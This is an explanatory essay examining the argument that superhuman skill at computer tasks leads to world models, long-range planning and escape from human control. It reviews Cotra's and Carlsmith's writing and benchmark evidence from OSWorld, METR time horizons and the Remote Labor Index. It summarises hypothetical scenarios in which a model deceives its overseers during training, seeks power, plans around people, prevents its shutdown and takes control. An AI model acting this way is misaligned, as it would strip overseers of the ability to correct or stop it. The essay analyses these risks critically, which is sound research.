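# Superhuman skill at computer tasks and what it implies for prediction, planning and escape from human control

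## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A computer task is a piece of skilled work done entirely on a computer. Programmers, analysts, accountants and many scientists spend most of their day on such tasks, and AI systems now carry out many of them. Some researchers argue that a system that became better than people at computer tasks would also gain a more general ability to foresee the results of its actions. They argue that it could then predict the behaviour of its overseers, the people who observe, test, correct and, if necessary, stop it, and plan around them.

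People have worried about machines that outthink their makers for about as long as there have been computers. Most of this particular argument comes from two long texts, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). Both authors then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on risks from AI.

### Language models, reinforcement learning and agents

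A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which are random at the start of training. A program feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction for the next word with the actual one, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this procedure, called gradient descent, over a huge amount of text produces a model that can continue almost any document, including one that opens with a question or an instruction.

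Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a game, and receives a score called the reward. The reward may come from a human judge, a game engine, or a test of whether code runs. Training then makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Predicting text only teaches a model what people tend to write, but reinforcement learning can teach it anything that scores well, including things no person has tried.

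Such a model can work as an agent if it is given software that lets it click, type and run programs. The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI speaks of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. In this argument, an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the result of each before choosing the next. An agent in this sense may or may not have an internal representation of the world. Lassiter and Bent describe an old distinction in the field between "deliberative" designs, which reason over an internal representation of their surroundings, and "reactive" designs, which have none and follow rules that link a stimulus directly to a response.

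### Cotra's scenario

Cotra's essay tells a story about a company called Magma and a model called Alex. Magma wants Alex to do research and development as a scientist working remotely would, by looking things up, answering email, joining calls, using design software, writing code and training other models. For simplicity, Cotra has Alex take in an image of a computer screen and output a keystroke.

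Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large and varied collections of data, including text and video. It then learns to imitate what a person would do at the same screen, perhaps from recordings of Magma employees' laptops. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning on tasks as different as mathematical puzzles, poker, software and business advice, with many of the rewards based on human judgement. Cotra named this recipe "human feedback on diverse tasks" and pointed out that AI companies were already using all of its ingredients in 2022. Alex differed from existing systems in the scale of its model and data, and in the range and difficulty of its tasks.

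Cotra argues that this would produce a general understanding of the world if the model had to predict many kinds of text with high accuracy. A model that has to predict only one narrow kind of text (her example is wedding announcements in the *New York Times*) can rely on memorised sentences. One that has to predict many kinds, but only moderately well, can rely on crude statistics of language. Neither shortcut is enough for high accuracy on many kinds of text, because there is too much to memorise and the statistics are too weak. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the principles behind the texts, such as how objects move, how causes produce effects and how people think. Those principles also apply in situations that never came up in training.

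Cotra expected the model to plan well because Magma wants it to do research, which requires finding clever routes to difficult, open-ended goals. Magma therefore fills the training with tasks that reward long-range planning, and would not accept a model that lacked the skill. Cotra allowed for another path, which she credited to Eric Drexler, in which many specialised models share the work and none plans well alone outside its own domain. But she thought it very likely that her recipe would produce a model that plans over about as wide a range as people do.

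Alex would also learn about itself. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model, how it is trained and tested, and who oversees it. Cotra expected Alex to have a high degree of it, because Alex could learn from people's ratings during training what they look for, and because its work would include research on models much like itself. Building on this, she argued that Alex would deceive its overseers during training and eventually try to take control.

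The whole story is conditional on three simplifying assumptions:

- **Racing forward.** Companies build the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before the point at which those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- **The recipe scales far.** Larger models and harder tasks are enough, with no change of strategy, to produce a system that advances science and technology by itself.
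- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard on good behaviour in day-to-day situations and take only the most basic measures against a takeover.

Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and safety as a starting point for discussing how to lower the risk, "not because I believe they are true". She called the assumption about scaling plausible but did not defend it. She argued that if all three hold, a takeover is more likely than not. She thought events were very unlikely to follow her story exactly. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and no clear line between a laboratory phase and release into the world.

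### Carlsmith's three properties

A year earlier, Carlsmith had worked backward from the danger, naming three properties an AI system would need before its pursuit of power could threaten humanity as a whole.

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power today. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and political or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means that the system has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and carries out those plans. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is broad and accurate enough for the system to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to prevent its own shutdown.

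If a system pursues power, its capability makes that pursuit worth taking seriously. Capability doesn't necessarily involve planning. Carlsmith thought that translating languages or classifying proteins might never require it. Planning links a system's objectives to its behaviour, because a system that chooses actions by their results has a use for anything that improves those results. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, already plans in this sense, but it models only the Go board. A system with strategic awareness also models the people who run it.

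For Carlsmith, a system counts as planning if it behaves so much like something that models outcomes and chooses among them that one can predict its behavior on that basis. It does not have to use any particular algorithm. A text predictor that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify, because it does not choose its output to achieve an objective. Carlsmith listed the lack of clarity in these concepts among the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

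Cotra and Carlsmith both separate capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do when it could. Cotra wrote that Alex is able to subdue humanity "if it were somehow inclined to", and she argued separately that it would be inclined to. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* makes finer distinctions. A language model may be capable of planning and still produce output that does not come from any plan. Even a system that plans for long-term goals would defy humans only if it found defiance worthwhile. Carlsmith compared it to an employee who wonders whether to hack her company's payment system. Her decision depends on the likely gain, the chance of success, what she would have to do along the way, the consequences of getting caught, and how content she is with honest work. He conceded that his earlier writing had been too vague about why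 a wide range of goals would favour seeking power.

### The six steps

Neither text sets out the route from computer tasks to escape from control as a single chain. Joined together, they give one with six steps:

1. A model beats skilled people across computer tasks.
2. Beating them requires an accurate *world model*, an internal representation from which a system can predict what follows from an action in a given situation.
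3. The model can therefore predict what its own actions lead to, including how people respond.
4. It can therefore *plan* over long periods: choose a sequence of actions by their predicted results, and revise it as results come in.
5. If its aims conflict with those of its overseers, it plans around them.
6. Such plans succeed, and the outcome is *escape from control*, a state in which the people responsible can no longer correct or stop the system.

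The first four steps concern capability. Step 5 introduces propensity as a condition, because a model whose aims agree with its overseers' could have excellent foresight and still give them no trouble. Step 6 concerns the model's capability relative to that of its opposition, which includes people, security measures and other AI systems.

The word "requires" in step 2 matters because, if a system can excel at computer tasks without a world model, skill would not prove that it has one, though some skilled systems might. Step 3 asks for more than a good general picture of the world, because the model has to predict what would happen *if it acted*, and the people affected may be watching for such actions. Step 4 involves longer time spans, and a system might foresee the next hour of its work well and the next year badly.

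One can accept such a chain of premises in part. Carlsmith gave each premise of his own, longer argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. From these he estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

### What "superhuman" can mean

People usually state step 1 simply by calling the model superhuman. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?" in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study. The answers determine how much is left to prove in the other five steps.

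Sometimes "superhuman" means only *faster*. Language models can take in several books in seconds. Speed alone does not make any single prediction more accurate, so it lends little support to the claim that the model foresees the effects of its actions. But it gives overseers less time to react, which affects whether a plan against them succeeds.

*Cheaper* matters because a company that can buy a day's skilled work for a fraction of a human wage can run a great many copies of the model. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, built an argument on the number of copies alone. Carlsmith's favourite threshold for human-level AI is the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

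Whether a system is *better than the average person* depends on which people are included in the average. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) uses skilled adults instead. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises it, a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and only a system that outperforms everyone is superhuman. The choice of group matters for a task like programming, where the median programmer is much more skilled than the median adult. The people who guard an advanced AI system are specialists, so a model that beats the average worker may still be less skilled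 than they are.

Whether a system is *better than the best expert* depends on which experts it is compared with. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, recruited 24 people with experience directly related to their tasks, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. That is a high bar, but it reflects the best of a few people rather than of a whole profession. Chess allows a stricter comparison. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a chess system an expected win rate of 98.8 per cent over the strongest human player of all time. It treats the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo as superhuman, while the *Levels of AGI* scale puts both one level lower, at "Virtuoso". The argument needs breadth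 as well as a high score, because a world model good enough for chess or Go contains very little beyond the board.

If "superhuman" means *better at everything*, the system's skills are broad by definition. Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. People use computers to forecast events, anticipate rivals and draw up plans, so on this reading step 1 already contains most of steps 3 and 4. This makes the argument shorter, and its proponents mainly have to show that such a system exists or soon will. Genewein and colleagues add that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

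Some writers would drop the comparison of scores altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to human baselines as the target and looks at how quickly a system adapts to a new task. That bears on the later steps of the argument, since companies do not set out to teach systems to get past their overseers. Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, asks what would happen to output if the humans left. At "adequacy", the machines can barely carry on alone. At "parity", losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the work goes better without people, as in chess, where a human partner is now a hindrance. She noted that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast time until it arrives.

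The gap between beating people at tasks and replacing them is already visible. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) reported that the model GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Skill also varies between tasks. In August 2026, Cotra wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that several AI systems had scored full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but that she knew of none that had organised a wedding for a hundred guests from start to finish. "Superhuman" is therefore easiest to check when it means better than the skilled people in the comparison on a named task, by a named measure (accuracy, speed or cost).

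## Are AI systems better than people at computer tasks?

AI systems are better than people at some computer tasks but not others. They do best on short tasks or tasks where a program can check the answer. They do worse than people on long tasks with many parts, and on work that only a person can judge.

### Short tasks on a real desktop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a popular benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, for testing whether a model can operate a computer. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Most evaluators skip eight that need a Google account, which leaves 361.

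Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A configuration file sets the machine's starting state, for example by opening a particular slide presentation. The model receives information about what is on the screen and an instruction, such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please". It responds with short pieces of code that move the mouse and press keys, observes the result, and continues until it decides it has finished. A script written for the task then checks only whether the machine is in the required end state, so the model can get there by any route. About 8 per cent of the tasks are impossible by design, and the model passes these only by reporting that it cannot do them.

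In 2024, people completed 72.36 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld and the best model completed 12.24 per cent. The models failed mostly because they could not find the right place on the screen to click or lacked knowledge of how the programs worked. In July 2025 the OSWorld team released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty.

Scores on the repaired version rose fast. The *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, on which Yutori, a maker of computer-use agents, republishes the official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9 per cent in July 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9 per cent in October. The first system on the list to pass the human figure was Simular's Agent S3, which scored 72.6 per cent in December 2025 by making ten attempts at each task and picking one. Single models passed the human figure in April 2026, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 reached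 73.1 per cent and H Company's Holo3 reached 80.4 per cent. By 7 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 stood at 86.0 per cent. The leader, at 90.2 per cent, was a system from Intelligence Indeed that wraps extra software around a model.

The human score of 72 per cent is a low standard for claiming superhuman skill. Epoch AI's task-by-task review of the benchmark notes that the human testers were college students. Their median time per task was two minutes, and Epoch AI suspects that many of the longer times came from students learning unfamiliar programs. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why people failed, but Epoch AI assumes a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. The OSWorld team has since repaired some of those tasks, so people might also score higher on the current version. The models have overtaken a group of students using partly unfamiliar software, and an experienced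 office worker would probably be harder to beat.

The tasks are also easy. Most take fewer than ten actions, and only 5 per cent take more than fifty. A typical task is to fill the background of an open image with green. About 15 per cent require only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and in roughly another 30 per cent the model can replace much of the clicking with a short program. A model that is good at code can therefore do well without being especially good with a mouse.

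Some tasks mainly test whether the model can guess what the user meant. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on three slides, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this meant the box or the text inside it. About a tenth of the tasks have serious errors, such as a wrong answer in the answer key. In one of them, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit", but the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10 per cent. With that many errors, the benchmark probably can't measure much beyond a score of 90 per cent, and further gains would mean little.

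### Whole workflows

In June 2026 the same laboratory released *OSWorld2.0*, a much harder successor with 108 tasks. Each is a complete piece of everyday or professional work across several sources and programs, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. New information can arrive during a task, and some of what the agent needs to know is not on the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (single actions such as a click or a command) per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

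Epoch AI explains that each task has about 27 checkpoints with different weights, because a single pass-or-fail check would reveal little about work this long. The *partial score* is the average share of checkpoint credit that an agent earns, and the *whole-task score* is the share of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint. If the checkpoints in a task had equal weight, an agent that passed 26 of the 27 would earn 96 per cent of the partial credit for that task but add nothing to its whole-task score.

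When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8 per cent, but it finished only 20.6 per cent of the tasks. Finished tasks get full credit in the partial score, so its average on the unfinished ones was (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6), or about 43 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used far less text but levelled off at finishing about 13 per cent of the tasks.

The agents often failed because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work. Inability to click or write code was rarely the cause. They struggled most when a task depended on facts about the situation that they had to work out for themselves.

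Newer models do better, but their published scores are partial scores, which are the easier measure. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, dated 3 September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 77.9 per cent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 72.6 and Claude Opus 5 with 70.6. Yutori, whose own model is listed at 65.2 per cent, combined the official results with figures from elsewhere because the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. A model with a partial score of 77.9 per cent could have any whole-task score up to that level, and the whole-task score would matter more to an employer who needs a finished tax return or a correct set of invoices.

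The models are already faster than people. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly 75. Both times are shorter than the human median of about 1.6 hours, although people and models may not have finished the same tasks.

### METR's time horizon

On a benchmark such as OSWorld, a rise from 70 to 80 per cent may be a larger or smaller advance than a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, depending on which tasks are in the set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid this problem by using the time a task takes skilled people as the measure of its difficulty. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured this way, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

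METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would distort the ordinary kind. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is:

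p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any k.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and k is 1. When p is 0.8, (t/h)^k is 0.25, so t is a quarter of 27 hours, or 6.75 hours. The model is at least 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of that length or shorter. The value k = 1 is only an illustration. METR found in a 2025 paper that 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86.

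| Reliability | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.86 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 per cent | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80 per cent | 6.75 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90 per cent | 3 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99 per cent | 16 minutes | 8 minutes |

The bottom row is calculated from the formula, not measured. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The table still gives a sense of how much the required reliability matters. A company can use a model that succeeds half the time if failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but where one mistake would ruin the result, the same model may be safe to use only for tasks of a few minutes.

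METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. People often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work alone. But a model with a horizon of 27 hours does not work for 27 hours, because agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. They are faster partly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things.

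A model can succeed about half the time overall on tasks as long as its horizon, yet always complete some of them and always fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some other property of the tasks must have mattered as well as their length, so nobody could have predicted from the horizon alone which tasks GPT-5 would fail.

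METR's comparison with humans is also biased, because its testers see each task for the first time. They take about as long as a new employee or an outside contractor would, which is often much longer than someone who already knows the project would need. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

By early 2026 the best models were also becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the next model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had few very long tasks, and many of those had only estimated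 human completion times. METR eventually warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. According to Cotra, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so it grew less than fourfold a year.

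Kinniment and colleagues also compared models with people directly. On the coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make a program perform as well as possible, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. This is much better evidence for step 1 than OSWorld, because the people were specialists and the tasks were hard. But it covers a narrower range of work, and the human times behind the longest horizons are less reliable. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The title also rounds a 27-hour horizon up to a working week. With k = 1, a model with that horizon would complete a 40-hour task about 40 per cent of the time.

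Two reanalyses help show which parts of the trend are reliable. In the first, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had biased the trend by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

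The second reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tested METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder by the same amount. It refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. A tenfold increase in the time horizon therefore does not represent a fixed gain in ability, and going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's assumption held up fairly well outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so the result casts more doubt on the early part of the curve than on recent growth.

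### Work that is hard to score

The tasks used to measure these horizons are tidier than most work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes benchmark tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do in their jobs. This matters because forecasters rely heavily on METR's graph. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

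METR largely accepts the point. In its 2025 paper, it found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of having a program check it. A colleague might reject code that passes its tests, for instance, because it is badly organised or impossible to maintain. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

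Models may be better at checkable tasks because reinforcement learning uses millions of rewards, which a program can easily supply if it can check the answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is mostly in programming and mathematics, two fields where programs can check answers and that AI companies have deliberately targeted. Checkable tasks are also convenient for benchmarks, so benchmarks tend to contain the kind of work on which models have had the most training. Their results may be a poor guide to how well models do other work.

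METR's update included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers marked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects that fitting one will remain difficult.

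AI companies' own records support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Their success varied widely with the type of work, and they completed 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some of this work is similar to what METR tests.

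In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using internal data from OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary, models were 80 per cent reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's graph were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A gap that large would mean that success on tidy tasks greatly exaggerates how useful models are at work.

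The comparison is rough. Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR measurements of those models. The companies' staff also choose which tasks to give agents. If they choose tasks they failed at themselves, or tasks nobody could do, the agents will look weaker than they are. Naam discusses the problem of impossible tasks in reply to critics. The direction of the gap is more credible than its size, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

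*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its own capabilities index. Results from one small employer with demanding standards can't be generalised to the whole economy, but the people who judged the work knew what they needed from it.

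### Paid work outside software

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is a broader test. It gives AI agents freelance projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. A paid professional has already completed each project. Human evaluators compare the two versions and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

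When the index came out, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The best rate had risen about sixfold, although part of the rise may come from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety introduced at the same time. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on more than four projects in five, though it scored 86 per cent on OSWorld-Verified that same summer.

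AI systems compare much better with people on GDPval, the OpenAI test on which GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts. Its tasks come from experienced professionals in dozens of occupations and involve producing work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

Both tests use a professional's work as the standard, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. GDPval provides a written brief and supporting files, and usually asks for a document. A freelance project may call for a three-dimensional model or a finished animation, which takes many more steps and requires the agent to judge the result by looking at it. Language models have also had far more practice with documents. Matching an expert's product on GDPval is still only part of a job, because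 someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the material.

### In which senses are they superhuman?

If "superhuman" means *faster*, step 1 holds for a wide range of tasks that models can complete. If it means *cheaper*, step 1 is less certain, because the cost of a result depends on how many attempts and how much computing power it takes. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

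The best models can safely be described as *better than the average person* at short desktop tasks. They are also *better than skilled professionals* at many coding and optimisation tasks with checkable answers, and METR's comparison is the strongest evidence for this. METR's testers were competent specialists, but beating them does not show that a model is *better than the best expert*. As of December 2026, models are not *better at everything*, given the results on freelance projects and on work that requires judgement.

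Step 1 is therefore true in a strong but narrow form. The later steps need a broader one, because overseers do not simply return a pass or a fail as a test suite does. On OSWorld 2.0, agents did worst when they had to infer hidden facts about their situation and keep up with changes to it. These failures are especially relevant because an accurate world model ought to help with both.

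## Does skill at long tasks require a model of the world?

An agent that can reach a wide range of distant goals must contain a good deal of information about the effects of its actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved a version of this claim in 2025. An agent that does well on a narrower set of tasks may contain very little of this information, even if the tasks are long. Experiments with small networks have produced clear examples. Step 2 of the argument is therefore sound for a general agent, but less certain for a system known only from its benchmark scores.

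### The pressure against memorising

Cotra's point that there is too much to memorise applies to actions as well as text. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. A driver who memorised one route for every pair of start and destination would need about 21 million routes, and one closed road would block many of them. With a map, the driver needs only the 9,846 stretches and a way to search them for a route.

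Most real systems probably lie somewhere between these two drivers. The LessWrong post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum from "glorified look-up tables", whose whole policy is fixed before use, to idealised agents that model their environment and adapt to it. The informal argument shows that varied tasks push a system away from the look-up table, but not how far.

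Some researchers doubted that the push for skill at long tasks leads to a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can look again whenever it needs to know something. A thermostat keeps a room warm this way without representing the boiler. A computer agent can likewise take a new screenshot after every click.

### A proof for general agents

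In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to answer this question mathematically. They point out that an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A machine that takes the same action in every state would meet this condition, so the theorem does not prove the claim people quote it for, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

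In their own proof, Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is always in one of a finite number of *states* and that the agent takes one of a finite number of *actions*. For each state s, action a and possible next state s′, the *transition probability* P is the chance that taking a in s leads to s′. On a desktop, s might be an open email draft, a the click on "send", and s′ a screen confirming that the message has gone. They define a world model as the full table of these probabilities. Anyone who has the table can simulate the environment under any plan.

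The agent is a *policy*, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns the next action. The simplest goal is to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be joined in a sequence, such as clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger. A goal can also offer alternatives, any one of which is enough to achieve it. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

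Richens and colleagues require the agent to meet a *regret bound*: for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent. An agent can therefore meet the bound even if it often fails at goals that are hard for every agent.

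The proof shows how an observer could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the observer wants to know how often clicking a certain button opens a certain page. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Both require the agent to click the button ten times, returning to the same screen before each click. One succeeds if the page opens at most r times, and the other if it opens more than r times. The two ways begin with different actions, so the agent's first move reveals which one it is pursuing.

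If the page opens with probability 0.3, the chance of at most two openings in ten clicks is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. The best agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. The observer raises r and notes where the choice switches. A switch at 3 happens only if P is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With a hundred clicks instead of ten, the range would be about a tenth as wide. The observer can fill in the whole table without watching the environment by repeating this for every state, action and next state.

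An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, because choosing the worse alternative costs little when the two are almost equally likely to succeed. This blurs the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can make up for poor performance, since the error at depth 101 is still at most 0.22 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9). The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with P = 0.01, even a perfect agent's error at depth 101 can be as high as 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat an event that happens one time in a hundred as if it never happens.

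A second theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate goals, which the next state must satisfy. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not whether its chance of success is 90 per cent or 20 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the transition probabilities from its policy, even roughly and even if the agent is optimal. The argument that skill requires a world model therefore applies to tasks with several steps, not to single clicks.

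They also tried the method on agents that break the theorem's conditions. They built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on longer and longer records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't cover any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for step 2, because real agents also fail completely at some tasks, but the test environment was tiny.

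The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate than "need". The proof shows that the policy contains the information and that an observer could extract it. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They also say they make no claim about what the agent "knows". Step 2 requires an internal representation from which the *system* can predict. An agent's choices could together reveal a probability that the agent never computes, much as a shopkeeper's prices reveal something about demand even if the shopkeeper has never drawn a demand curve.

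### When the agent can't see everything

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that the transition probabilities never change, and that it can reach every state from every other. A computer agent sees a screen, but not the server behind a web page or what a colleague intends to send in an hour. In 2026 several researchers dropped the full-observation assumption, with different results.

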